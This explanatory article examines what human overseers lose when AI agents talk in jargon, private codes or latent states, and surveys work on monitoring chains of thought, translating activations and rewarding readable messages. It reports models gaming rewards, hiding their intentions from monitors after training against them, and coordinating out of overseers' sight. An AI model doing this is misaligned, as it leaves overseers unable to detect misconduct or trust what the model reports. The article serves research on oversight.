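| Hanabi: Other-Play | 23.97 → 23.93 | 2.52 → 15.32 | 0.3% |
| Hanabi: learning the players' rules | 24.48 → 24.28 | 4.41 → 21.97 | 1% |
| Cat and dog: removing the wall | 10 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 50% |
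| Overcooked: Other-Play | 172 → 149 | 36 → 47 | 68% |

The row on the players' rules comes from a method by Chirra and colleagues, in which a neural network learns through self-play but is penalised for departing from a program that follows the written rules. The unfamiliar partner in that row is the bot that uses those rules.

In Hanabi, training for strangers lowers scores with familiar partners so little that almost any contact with strangers justifies it. The game has many good ways to play, and some are also easy for others to follow. In the cat and dog game, the only strategy that is safe with strangers gives up half the points. In Overcooked, Other-Play lost more with familiar partners than it gained with strangers, though scores varied widely between runs. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a varied population of partners, did worse still, with 22 points with familiar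 partners and 1 with strangers.

The formula counts points, so it understates the case for caution where one misunderstanding can do lasting damage. Hayler and colleagues prefer agents that miss some chances to cooperate over agents that act on a convention their partner doesn't share. That seems right for payments or traffic, where partners often meet once and mistakes can do serious harm. Two agents that will work together for months can tolerate a few failed exchanges while they agree on a better code.

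The choice of reward is at least as important for more capable models. Chirra and colleagues asked the same models to write Overcooked programs that would score as high as possible either with their own partner or with independently built partners. Stronger models did better at whichever goal they were given. When the goal was a high score with their own partner, stronger models also showed a larger gap between their scores with familiar partners and with strangers, because they were better at exploiting conventions shared only with their own partner.

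## What do human overseers lose when agents stop using human language?

A person who oversees a team of agents is another partner the agents never trained with. But overseers rarely join in the work, and they read messages mainly to check on it, often with the help of a monitoring model. How much they lose when messages become unreadable depends on what they use the messages for.

### What an overseer uses messages for

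Suppose a company has three agents that pay its suppliers. One checks each invoice, another approves it and a third sends the money. The checker sees that a supplier's bank details have changed and writes "new account number, hold until confirmed". The approver approves the invoice anyway, and the money goes to a fraudster.

If the agents write in English, a monitor might read the warning in time and stop the payment. It might also spot misconduct, such as a message from the approver saying "pay this before the audit". After the loss, an investigator can read the messages to find out whether the checker missed the change or the approver ignored the warning. If different companies supplied the two agents, the same messages help settle which company is responsible. And if the approver has to be switched off, an employee can take over, because the earlier messages explain the status of each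 invoice.

The GlossoGen researchers warn in their post for Schmidt Sciences that unreadable languages make collusion and cheating harder to detect and errors harder to analyse. They also warn that a person can't take over from an agent if they can't interpret its earlier exchanges.

Jargon does much less damage than a private language or latent communication:

| What the overseer wants to do | Jargon | Private language | Latent communication |
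|---|---|---|---|
| Spot misconduct | Possible with a glossary | Only after decoding the language | Not from the messages themselves |
| Trace an error | Possible, unless a key term is vague | Can see who sent a message and when, but not what it meant | The same, if the system records the messages |
| Assign responsibility | Possible, though companies may dispute a term | Can prove that a message arrived, but not that it was a warning | The same, if the system records the messages |
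| Take an agent's place | After some practice | After learning the language | Only with a translator that works in both directions |

A company can keep a complete log of messages in a private language and learn little from it. The log might show that the checker sent "@K3" at 10:02 and that the approver approved the invoice at 10:03, without showing what the message meant. SmarterArticles reports that Satya Nitta, the executive chair of Emergence, said of the simulated towns that observing agents is not the same as understanding them. A private language made of ordinary English words is worse, because the overseer may not realise there is anything to decode.

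Latent messages also take a lot of storage to record. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the CacheBack experiments, the full cache for 10,000 tokens is about 1.5 gigabytes. Each day, a team that sent a thousand such messages would add about 1.5 terabytes to its log. An investigator who had the same model and the text it had read could recompute the cache instead, but the result would still be numbers rather than readable text.

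Readability also depends on the reader. Researchers have mostly used less capable models as monitors, and these may not understand a message that a leading model follows easily. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) argues that developers should assess how well weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning.

### The case for keeping text readable

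The most developed argument concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it a unique opportunity for safety because a monitor can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote the paper, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it.

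A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, with information passing from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text. Models also learn from human writing in pretraining, so by default people can understand what they write.

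Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a tendency to think out loud. A model may write down its plans on an easy task without needing to, and could stop doing so, but on a hard enough task it has to write something. They think the most serious misconduct, such as long-term sabotage, probably requires hard reasoning, though they leave this as an open question.

Messages between agents can be necessary in a similar way. If only the checker has seen the new account number, the approver can't learn it unless the checker passes it on. But a necessary message may still be unreadable to humans, and a latent channel can carry the information without any text.

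Models have often written openly in their reasoning about what they were doing and why. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw, or explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. They also cite evidence that a monitor can catch more misconduct by reading the reasoning than by watching actions alone.

They expect this advantage to be fragile. Training that rewards only results may let the text drift from ordinary English, and new kinds of model may reason in numbers without writing anything down. They want developers to measure how well monitors can use the reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding which models to train and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning was easier to monitor. But they would accept a small loss of readability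 if it made a model much safer in other ways.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, takes a harder line. In a May 2024 interview, Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, he asked whether people should "pull the plug" when agents develop their own language, and said that agents communicating and acting in ways humans don't understand would be "the limit". According to Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he asked the audience at the 2025 TED conference to imagine that they were agents and had invented a more efficient computer language. "The correct answer is unplug you, right?" he said, because people wouldn't know whether the agents were doing something terrible or something amazing.

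An advantage of Schmidt's rule is that nobody has to prove harm before acting. But it's less clear when the rule should apply. In Emergence World, for example, much of the difficulty came from jargon that a reader could learn. Taken literally, the rule would also end the GlossoGen experiments, which Schmidt's foundation supports and whose agents, by default, can't act outside the simulation. The rule makes more sense for agents that can move money, change software or do other things that are hard to reverse.

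Schmidt told Noema that monitoring would be too hard for people alone and that AI would end up checking AI. If so, a language that a trusted monitoring model can read might be acceptable even if people can't read it. People would then have to trust the monitor's account of what the agents said.

### Do models need the text that people can't read?

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose reported that several reasoning models wrote passages people couldn't follow but still made some use of them in reaching their answers. If so, an overseer who reads only the clear parts could miss reasoning that affected the answer.

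The best-known result in that paper, on DeepSeek's R1 model, has since failed to replicate. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 science questions, but used a different company to host the model. GPT-4o again graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. The share of correct answers rose slightly, from 37% to 41%.

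The worst gibberish also tended to accompany wrong answers. On questions where R1's reasoning had originally scored 7 or more on average, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with the original host and 48% with the new one. The original host had probably set up the model badly.

Jose accepted the criticism and said the paper didn't support some of its conclusions. Jose still thinks other results show that models get some use out of illegible reasoning, and points out that such text could help a model even if clear text would help it more. Jose sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between legibility and accuracy.

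Unreadable reasoning can have causes other than a hosting fault. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that o3 learned this because it was efficient, since repeating a word saves nothing. The commenter thinks the wording drifted because no reward kept it close to human writing. This explanation matches what happens between agents when they are rewarded only for results. An overseer can't tell from reading such a phrase whether the model's reasoning depends on it.

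### The case for watching actions instead

Readable text can leave out what an overseer needs to know. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways that monitoring reasoning can fail: the text may lack the relevant information, it may express it in a form that people or other models can't easily understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear statement. Only the second is a problem of language. If the approver in the payments team plans to ignore warnings but never mentions it, writing in perfect English doesn't help the overseer. For this reason, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is how much of the relevant reasoning the text includes.

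Korbak and colleagues admit that a model can reason harmfully in its internal states while its text looks innocent, and that monitoring could then create a false sense of safety. This becomes more likely as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down. Recent models have improved enough at this that *Monitorability Is Trainable* says the future of such monitoring is already in doubt.

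OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some reassurance, because a model that can't easily control its reasoning text will find it hard to disguise its intentions there. This is less reassuring about messages to other agents, which are closer to a model's ordinary output. Training often shapes that output to look helpful and harmless, so a message may reveal less about the model's intentions than its reasoning does.

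An overseer can check agents' actions whatever language the agents use. The payments team still has to send the bank an amount and an account number. If the bank had blocked transfers to new accounts until an employee phoned the supplier, the fraud would have failed even if the agents had communicated only in hidden states. Similarly, when agents write software, people can run the program and test it.

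But someone has to know in advance which actions to check. A rule about new account numbers won't catch an approver that favours one supplier in a hundred small decisions, each defensible on its own. The messages might reveal the reason for the pattern before much money is lost. Checks on actions therefore defend well against harms that a company can describe beforehand, but less well against plans it hasn't thought of. Agents may also coordinate out of their overseers' sight, as in the 2026 Hugging Face incident that Schmidt Sciences describes, and reading the messages they send openly won't reveal that.

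### Testing whether a message changes anything

Even a true and readable message may have no effect on the agent that receives it. Ryan Lowe and colleagues showed this in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), using agents that could message each other while playing simple games. In some cases, an agent's messages gave information about its own next move, so the pair seemed to be communicating, but its partner ignored them. They call the sender's half of communication positive signalling and the receiver's half positive listening, and a person reading the transcript sees only the signalling.

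To test for listening, a researcher keeps everything else the receiver can see the same, replaces the message and records whether the receiver acts differently. The strength of the effect is

influence = average of log₂ [ p(action given message) / p(action) ]

where the average is over the messages the sender might send and the actions that might follow. Suppose the checker sends "clear" and "hold" equally often. If the approver pays 90% of the time after "clear" and 10% of the time after "hold", the influence is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1. If it pays 90% of the time after either message, the influence is zero, and the warnings in the log were never protecting anyone.

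The test doesn't require anyone to understand the message, so it also works for private languages and hidden states. The experiments that gave receivers a latent message from the wrong task used the same idea. For the fraudulent invoice, an investigator could restore the approver to its state before the decision and run it with and without the checker's message. If it approves the invoice either way, the fault lies in how the approver makes decisions, not in the checker's wording.

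The result doesn't show what the message meant or whether it was true, since a lie can also strongly influence the receiver. A message that has no effect in one test may matter in another situation, so an investigator has to test several situations. The test also requires a copy of the receiver, which a company may not have if the agent belongs to someone else.

### Translating a machine language

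If an overseer could translate the agents' language, the agents might keep its advantages without becoming opaque. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein tried to translate the lists of numbers that agents sent each other. Their method matched each list to the human message that would give a listener the most similar beliefs about the sender's situation.

In one of their games, two drivers had to avoid a collision without seeing each other. Suppose a machine signal leads a listener to think there is an 80% chance that the other car is turning left and a 20% chance that it is going straight. If "turning left" produces beliefs of 90% and 10%, and "go ahead" produces 50% and 50%, then "turning left" is the better translation because its beliefs are closer to the signal's. The method works in both directions, so a person and an agent can play together. However,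 it requires records of people doing the same task, and its translations are limited to phrases those people used.

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, don't need such records. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An activation is one of the lists of numbers that make up a model's internal state. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short English description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

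average of ‖ original activation − reconstructed activation ‖²

so the verbaliser earns more reward when its description helps the reconstructor. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks an activation into components which someone then has to label.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. However, the descriptions often contained false details. For example, the NLA might name a king whom a text about a dynasty never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring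 tokens, which are more likely to be right.

### Can an overseer trust the translation?

An NLA's verbaliser and reconstructor are also a sender and a receiver with a task reward, so many codes can earn them the same score. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a good reconstruction can't guarantee a truthful description. Suppose the verbaliser consistently writes "refused" for "approved" and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructed activation and the score stay the same, but a person who reads the description learns the opposite of the truth.

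In practice, the verbaliser starts by writing summaries in ordinary English and is penalised during training for moving too far from that starting point. This makes a complete swap unlikely, but the reconstruction score still doesn't favour true summaries. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA with implausible descriptions and another with ordinary ones. The first recovered 68% of the variation in the activations and the second 70%. A judge found only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. Before the reconstruction training, 21% of the second's claims had been judged plausible.

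Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell true claims from false ones. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user had asked for, and up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims. Another model read the NLA's description and chose the account that the description best supported.

The wording can sometimes give away the true account, so Denamganaï repeated the test with a description of a different conversation. The measure is how much the right description improves on this baseline:

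gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For the Qwen model, the score was 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was 26%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained nearly 100%, partly because another model had already used the conversations to filter the false accounts. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation the activation came from. An overseer could use them to learn that two agents were discussing a supplier's bank details, but not to tell reliably whether the checker had said "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

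In that test, a reader could find the answer in the conversation without an NLA. A second experiment looked for something the transcript doesn't show. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Denamganaï compared the two runs to tell whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple statistical classifier could often detect this from the activation. On one set of questions, it scored 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet none of the NLAs' 1,095 descriptions mentioned the hint.

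The experiment covered only two small models, with one NLA each, and read the activation at a single point, so an NLA might have picked up the hint elsewhere. Still, it shows that the English description of an activation can leave out information the activation contains about why the model acted.

Denamganaï also tested whether the two parts of each NLA had developed a private language by giving its descriptions to the other NLA's reconstructor. Gemma's reconstructor did as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did, but in one version of the test, Qwen's reconstructor gained 12 points less from Gemma's descriptions than Gemma's own did. A translator that writes in English can therefore still develop conventions that outsiders miss.

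NLAs are improving, but more training alone isn't enough. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Changing the target from a single activation to a range of possible ones kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in false details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended NLAs so that they make fewer false claims and can draw on several layers and positions at once. In their tests, every measure improved early in training, but some that matter for audits could get worse if training went on too long.

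These studies all examine activations inside a single model. A latent message between agents may contain hundreds of hidden states, or a cache with numbers from every layer, and training may have compressed it into a form that the NLA was not trained on. When agents mostly pass on what they have read, as in CacheBack, an overseer would do better to read the original documents. An NLA is more useful when the sender's own conclusions matter and are not written down, but its claims are also hardest to check in those cases.

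For now, such translations are better for finding messages that deserve a closer look than for deciding who was at fault. They are even less suited to letting a person take an agent's place, because that person would also have to send messages. The reconstructor can turn English into activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to change a rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning. They replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description with "mouse" and words related to it, then fed the resulting difference in activations back into the model. This worked about half the time.

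## Can human-readable messages be rewarded, and at what cost?

Translating unreadable messages afterwards is unreliable, so a developer may prefer to train agents to write readable ones. The reward formula then gives readability a positive weight *b*. Developers have to score readability automatically, and each scoring method rewards something slightly different.

### Staying close to a pretrained model

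The simplest method is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which slows a model's drift away from its original English:

task reward − β × D(new model ‖ original model)

The divergence D adds up over all possible messages *m*:

D = sum of p_new(m) × ln [ p_new(m) / p_original(m) ]

Suppose the original model wrote a certain code word 1% of the time and the new model always writes it. D is then ln 100, or about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. Always using the code word therefore improves the model's overall score only if the reward for it exceeds the reward for English by more than about 0.46.

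The penalty applies to every kind of change. A model that learns to report a fault it used to overlook also moves away from its original probabilities, even if the report is in perfect English. A high β therefore protects the language but slows learning of the task.

In practice, β can be tiny. The Chinese company DeepSeek set it at 0.001 in the first stage of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That value would reduce the penalty in the example to less than 0.005. DeepSeek also replaced the comparison model with the latest version every 400 training steps, so the penalty limited how fast the language could change but not how much it could change overall.

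### Fluent English that people misunderstand

An experiment from 2020 shows what such methods can miss. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used a referential game with two computer-made scenes and identified three kinds of drift:

| Kind of drift | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The message is no longer grammatical | "it is camping camping" |
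| Semantic | A word changes its meaning | "Tree" refers to the ground |
| Pragmatic | The message is good English and true, but the partner reads more into it than a person would | "Mike has a hat", when he has one in both scenes |

In the example of pragmatic drift, a person could only guess which scene the speaker meant, but the listening agent chose correctly. The agents had come to use the sentence to signal some other difference between the scenes, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture, and someone reading the log would see nothing wrong.

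The researchers trained speakers in several ways, usually with a listening agent that learned at the same time. They then tested each speaker with that listener and with people. These are the results for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would be right half the time:

| How the speaker learned | Agent listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, with invented symbols | 98% | 50% |
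| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Human captions, then task reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and task reward together | 94% | 71% |
| The same, with ten times the weight on captions | 90% | 69% |
| Task reward for choosing among captions from an unchanged model | 83% | 86% |

The KL penalty prevented the worst repetition and helped human listeners. Even so, people understood the penalised speaker less often than one that had learned from captions and never played the game.

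Mixing human examples with the task reward means minimising

task loss + λ × error in predicting human captions

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 made the messages look much more like ordinary English, but people were no better at choosing the right scene, so fluency was evidently a poor guide to whether people would understand the messages.

The best method kept the captioning model unchanged. The model produced 20 candidate captions, and a separate part of the speaker learned from the task reward which one to send. This prevented the speaker from inventing words, but pragmatic drift was still possible. When the candidates were captions written by people and only the choosing part learned, the agent listener was right 88% of the time and human listeners were right 92% of the time. When both agents' vision networks also kept learning, the agent listener's accuracy rose to 96% and human listeners'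 accuracy fell to 88%.

For the speaker with the KL penalty, training with a fixed listener also raised people's success rate from 69% to 75%. A fixed partner gave Facebook's negotiating bots similar protection.

These speakers were small networks with a narrow vocabulary. Lazaridou and colleagues warned that choosing among candidate messages would work poorly if a more general model rarely produced a suitable one. Developers have continued to combine human examples with task rewards in much larger models, including R1.

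### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and for marking where the reasoning began and ended. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and a further reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

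DeepSeek added this language reward directly to the other rewards. If 180 of 200 words are in English, the language reward is 0.9, and replacing the other 20 words with English would add 0.1. If a correct answer earns 1, mixing languages this much increases the expected total reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

To measure the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent and left results in mathematics about the same, but made results in coding slightly worse. DeepSeek used the reward anyway because people prefer readable reasoning.

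The human-style examples may have lowered performance more at first. An early version of R1 solved 59.0% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, while R1-Zero solved 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. After further training, R1 solved 79.8%, but it trailed R1-Zero on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, 78.8% to 88.1%. R1 and R1-Zero differ in too many ways for these scores to isolate the effect of readability on performance.

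The language reward is also a crude measure. OpenAI's o3 wrote the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which would earn a perfect score because every word is English.

A model that reasons in English when asked in English may not match the language of the question in other languages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek used in its comparison. The model reasoned in the language of the question when asked in English or Chinese, but often didn't when asked in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that reinforcement learning pushes reasoning back towards the language that dominated pretraining. An overseer who reads only Swahili might therefore get reasoning in English and be unable to read it.

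### Matching numbers to sentences

Some agents exchange lists of numbers instead of words. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) introduces LangGround, a method for training such agents to send numbers that correspond to English sentences.

Language models first play the task through a text interface, and the researchers record what they say in each situation. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Smaller agents then learn the same task by minimising

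task loss + λ × sum of [ 1 − similarity(message, recorded sentence) ]

The similarity between two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. To read a message, a person looks up the recorded sentence whose numbers are closest to the message's, such as "moving down from (0, 3)".

In a pursuit game, the agents did about as well as those trained with the best competing methods. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, they finished faster than all the others. Making the messages readable did not visibly hurt performance, probably because the recorded sentences came from competent players and so also taught the agents something about the task.

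The messages had a similarity of about 0.8 to the recorded sentences, which leaves about a third of a message's squared length in directions that the sentence doesn't account for. A message could therefore contain information missing from its translation. The match also depended on how many situations had a recorded sentence. In situations without one, similarity was 0.67 when three quarters of all situations had sentences and 0.30 when half did.

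Li and colleagues then teamed two agents trained with LangGround with a language model they had not trained with. In the harder version of the pursuit game, these teams took 15.5 steps on average, compared with 17.5 for teams using a leading method without human language. In the rescue mission, LangGround's teams were slower, at 23.2 steps compared with 20.3. Results varied widely and each condition had only 24 runs, so neither difference is reliable. The researchers think that harder tasks cause messages to shift away from human language and towards whatever helps the team.

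*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach by training agents both to write and to interpret descriptions of what they observe. These agents outperformed agents that invented their own codes, and they worked better with new partners. Du and colleagues, who also reward compression, see a three-way conflict between performance, efficiency and readability.

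### Words that are useful for more than one task

Human words are seldom made for a single job. People use "blue" both to avoid a blue box and to find a blue cup. Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, tried in 2022 to give agents a similar kind of vocabulary. Their agents maximise

λ_U × usefulness − λ_I × error in reconstructing what the speaker saw − λ_C × bits of information per message

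Agents rewarded only for usefulness develop a code for one task. If they are rewarded only for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers call informativeness, they describe everything, including irrelevant details, and if only the last term counts, they say nothing.

The researchers tested this by having a speaker name 330 colours so that a listener could tell them apart. They then compared the agents' colour categories with those in 110 human languages. The average difference was 0.16 with all three terms and 0.42 with usefulness alone. In a navigation game, more weight on informativeness also made the agents learn faster and perform better. A follow-up, *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, found that this extra weight helped agents handle harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

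Human-like categories don't make a language readable, because a person still needs a glossary to learn which signals cover the same colours as human words. The network that reconstructs what the speaker saw learns alongside the speaker, so a private code can score well on informativeness. This reward is therefore better at making a language general than at making it readable.

### Text that a weaker model can check

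A more direct test of readability is whether a less capable reader can follow and judge the text. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI based a reward on this test, using grade-school mathematics. They rewarded a "helpful" version of a strong model for correct solutions that a small checking model accepted. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the checker would learn to spot them. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful version's solutions.

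A checkable argument gives the reader something to verify, which fluent wording alone doesn't. But the method needs problems with known answers, so that the checker can learn when it was wrong. That would make it harder to apply to a message such as "the supplier seems unreliable".

### Must higher reward make reasoning less readable?

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (October 2026) argue that there is a limit to what any such method can achieve. They studied single models, not agents that send messages to each other. The models write out their reasoning before answering and earn reward only for correct answers.

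They define language drift as

drift = average over prompts of D(human ‖ model)

D compares how likely people and the model are to produce each combination of reasoning and answer. Nobody knows the human probabilities exactly, but the proofs only require that they exist and stay fixed.

Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only correct answers puts no upper limit on drift. Their proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the best answer but first writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write. Blending more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, while drift grows without limit. The theorem formalises the earlier point that a task reward does not depend on wording.

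The next theorem puts a finite limit on drift in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples. Drift is limited because the model has to match the examples at least as well as it did at the start, and the examples are a fixed distance from human language.

The last theorem, the most worrying for overseers, shows that for any cap on drift, a higher cap allows a higher reward. The ideal model always gives the answer most likely to be correct, while people occasionally give each of the other answers, and that difference alone makes the ideal model's drift infinite under the definition. Blending a little of the ideal model into any model that satisfies the cap raises the reward. If the original model already had the highest reward the cap allows, the blend must exceed the cap. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that reasoning can't be made easier to monitor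 without harming performance on the most advanced tasks.

The theorem doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Their measure can be split exactly into two parts:

total drift = drift in the reasoning + average drift in the answer, given the reasoning

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and people choose the right one 90% of the time whatever reasoning they write. A model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do but is right 99% of the time. Its total drift is 0.14, all of it from the answers. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, the drift is 0.37, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, even though a person could read the reasoning just as easily in every case.

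Sullivan and Koller accept that the extra drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a task people find very hard, human reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that wrote the same reasoning but answered correctly would have to mean something different by it. This concern is reasonable for a model that copies people's mistakes. But a model could instead write a correct argument in plain English that few people would have thought of. The measure would count this argument as drift because people rarely write it, even if they could follow every line.

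The theorem doesn't show that readable reasoning must lower reward, or give the size of any reduction. Sullivan and Koller leave the size open and say that some tasks may need very little drift for a good result. They have not tested the theorem experimentally. DeepSeek's slight loss in coding is consistent with the theorem, but it could also have an unrelated cause.

### When does drift appear in practice?

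The experiments do test whether reinforcement learning leads to more drift than imitation. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, five times with each method. Three other models then read part of the reasoning, without seeing the question, and guessed what answer the trained model would give. In the last column, a negative number means that the readers found reasoning from reinforcement learning harder to follow than reasoning from imitation, when the two versions were about equally accurate:

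| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after imitation | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, while Llama and Gemma had more to learn. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of inventing another question. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour, not whenever a developer uses reinforcement learning.

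That explanation is plausible, but it relies on one set of problems and on the only model without drift, Qwen, which differs from the others in more than its starting ability. Readers may also have failed to guess answers because the reasoning was muddled, not because its language was unusual. For example, one model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after imitation. They seem to have developed different habits, much like agents that do badly in cross-play. If so, training a monitor on the same problems as another model doesn't guarantee that it can follow that model's reasoning.

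A fixed partner gives messages between agents some protection against becoming unreadable to humans. A model's private reasoning lacks that protection because it only has to help the model itself.

### When wording improves but tells the overseer less

A readability reward can also make messages clearer but still leave the overseer misinformed. It scores the text, so a model may learn to improve the text without changing its behaviour. If training rewards the approver in the payments team for clear explanations, the approver might learn to write "I confirmed the new account with the supplier" whether or not it had done so, which would raise its score but make its explanations less reliable.

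The risk is greater if the reward includes a monitor's judgement of the reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on such a reward can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. The monitor then detects less misconduct, and the developer may wrongly conclude that training has worked. A developer who relies on a monitor therefore has good reason not to train the model on that monitor's judgements.

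In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning can become misleading even without any reward for how it reads. They gave three models instructions that conflicted with the reward. For example, they asked for a response within a word limit but rewarded responses that exceeded it. Some responses grew to three times the limit, while in their reasoning the models still discussed how to stay within it.

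On average, the models followed the faulty reward instead of the instruction in 87% of cases. A monitor that read the request and the reasoning, but not the response, caught only 18% of these. Much of the reasoning was in clear English, so a reward for ordinary wording wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### Teaching a model to state what its reward favours

Yan and Hewitt's remedy, Reward Description Training, is meant to make the reasoning reflect the actual reward. The developer doesn't need to know beforehand what is wrong with the reward.

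1. Train the model once. Every ten steps, save its responses to 50 test questions, along with their rewards.
2. Pick the five questions whose rewards varied most. Ask another language model to compare the responses and write eight possible descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. Add each description to the prompt of an untrained copy of the model. Keep the one that raises its reward most.
4. Start training again from the original model, with the description in the prompt for half of the responses. When updating the model, leave the description out, so that the model learns to state the goal without being told it.

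The researchers include the description only half the time. If they always included it, nearly all the reasoning would mention it, in good and bad responses alike, so training would not favour mentioning it.

To measure the effect, they also trained models with the correct reward and calculated

monitor score = share flagged after training on the faulty reward × share not flagged after training on the correct reward

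A perfect monitor scores 1. These are averages over the three models:

| What the prompt asked for | What the faulty reward favoured | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response within a word limit | A response over the limit | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| A fair comparison of two equally good responses | The response from Google's Gemini | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Code that passes every test | Code that passes some tests but not all | 0.17 | 0.82 |

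The monitor now caught 85% of cases where a model followed the faulty reward, up from 18%. The reasoning included statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". On a stricter score, which also penalises the monitor for flagging harmless responses from a badly trained model, the average rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

The models still misbehaved in 79% of cases, so the method mostly makes misconduct easier to see. It also leads to more false alarms. When the reward correctly favoured rating two equally good responses the same, the description included an instruction to aim for a tie "regardless of response quality". A monitor could easily mistake this for cheating.

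Another test suggests why the original reasoning was hard to monitor. On the word-limit task, an untrained model exceeded the limit about as often when Yan and Hewitt gave it the original reasoning as when they gave it the new reasoning. The original reasoning led to a long response by listing many topics to cover, but it didn't state that a long response was the aim. After Reward Description Training, the reasoning stated this aim.

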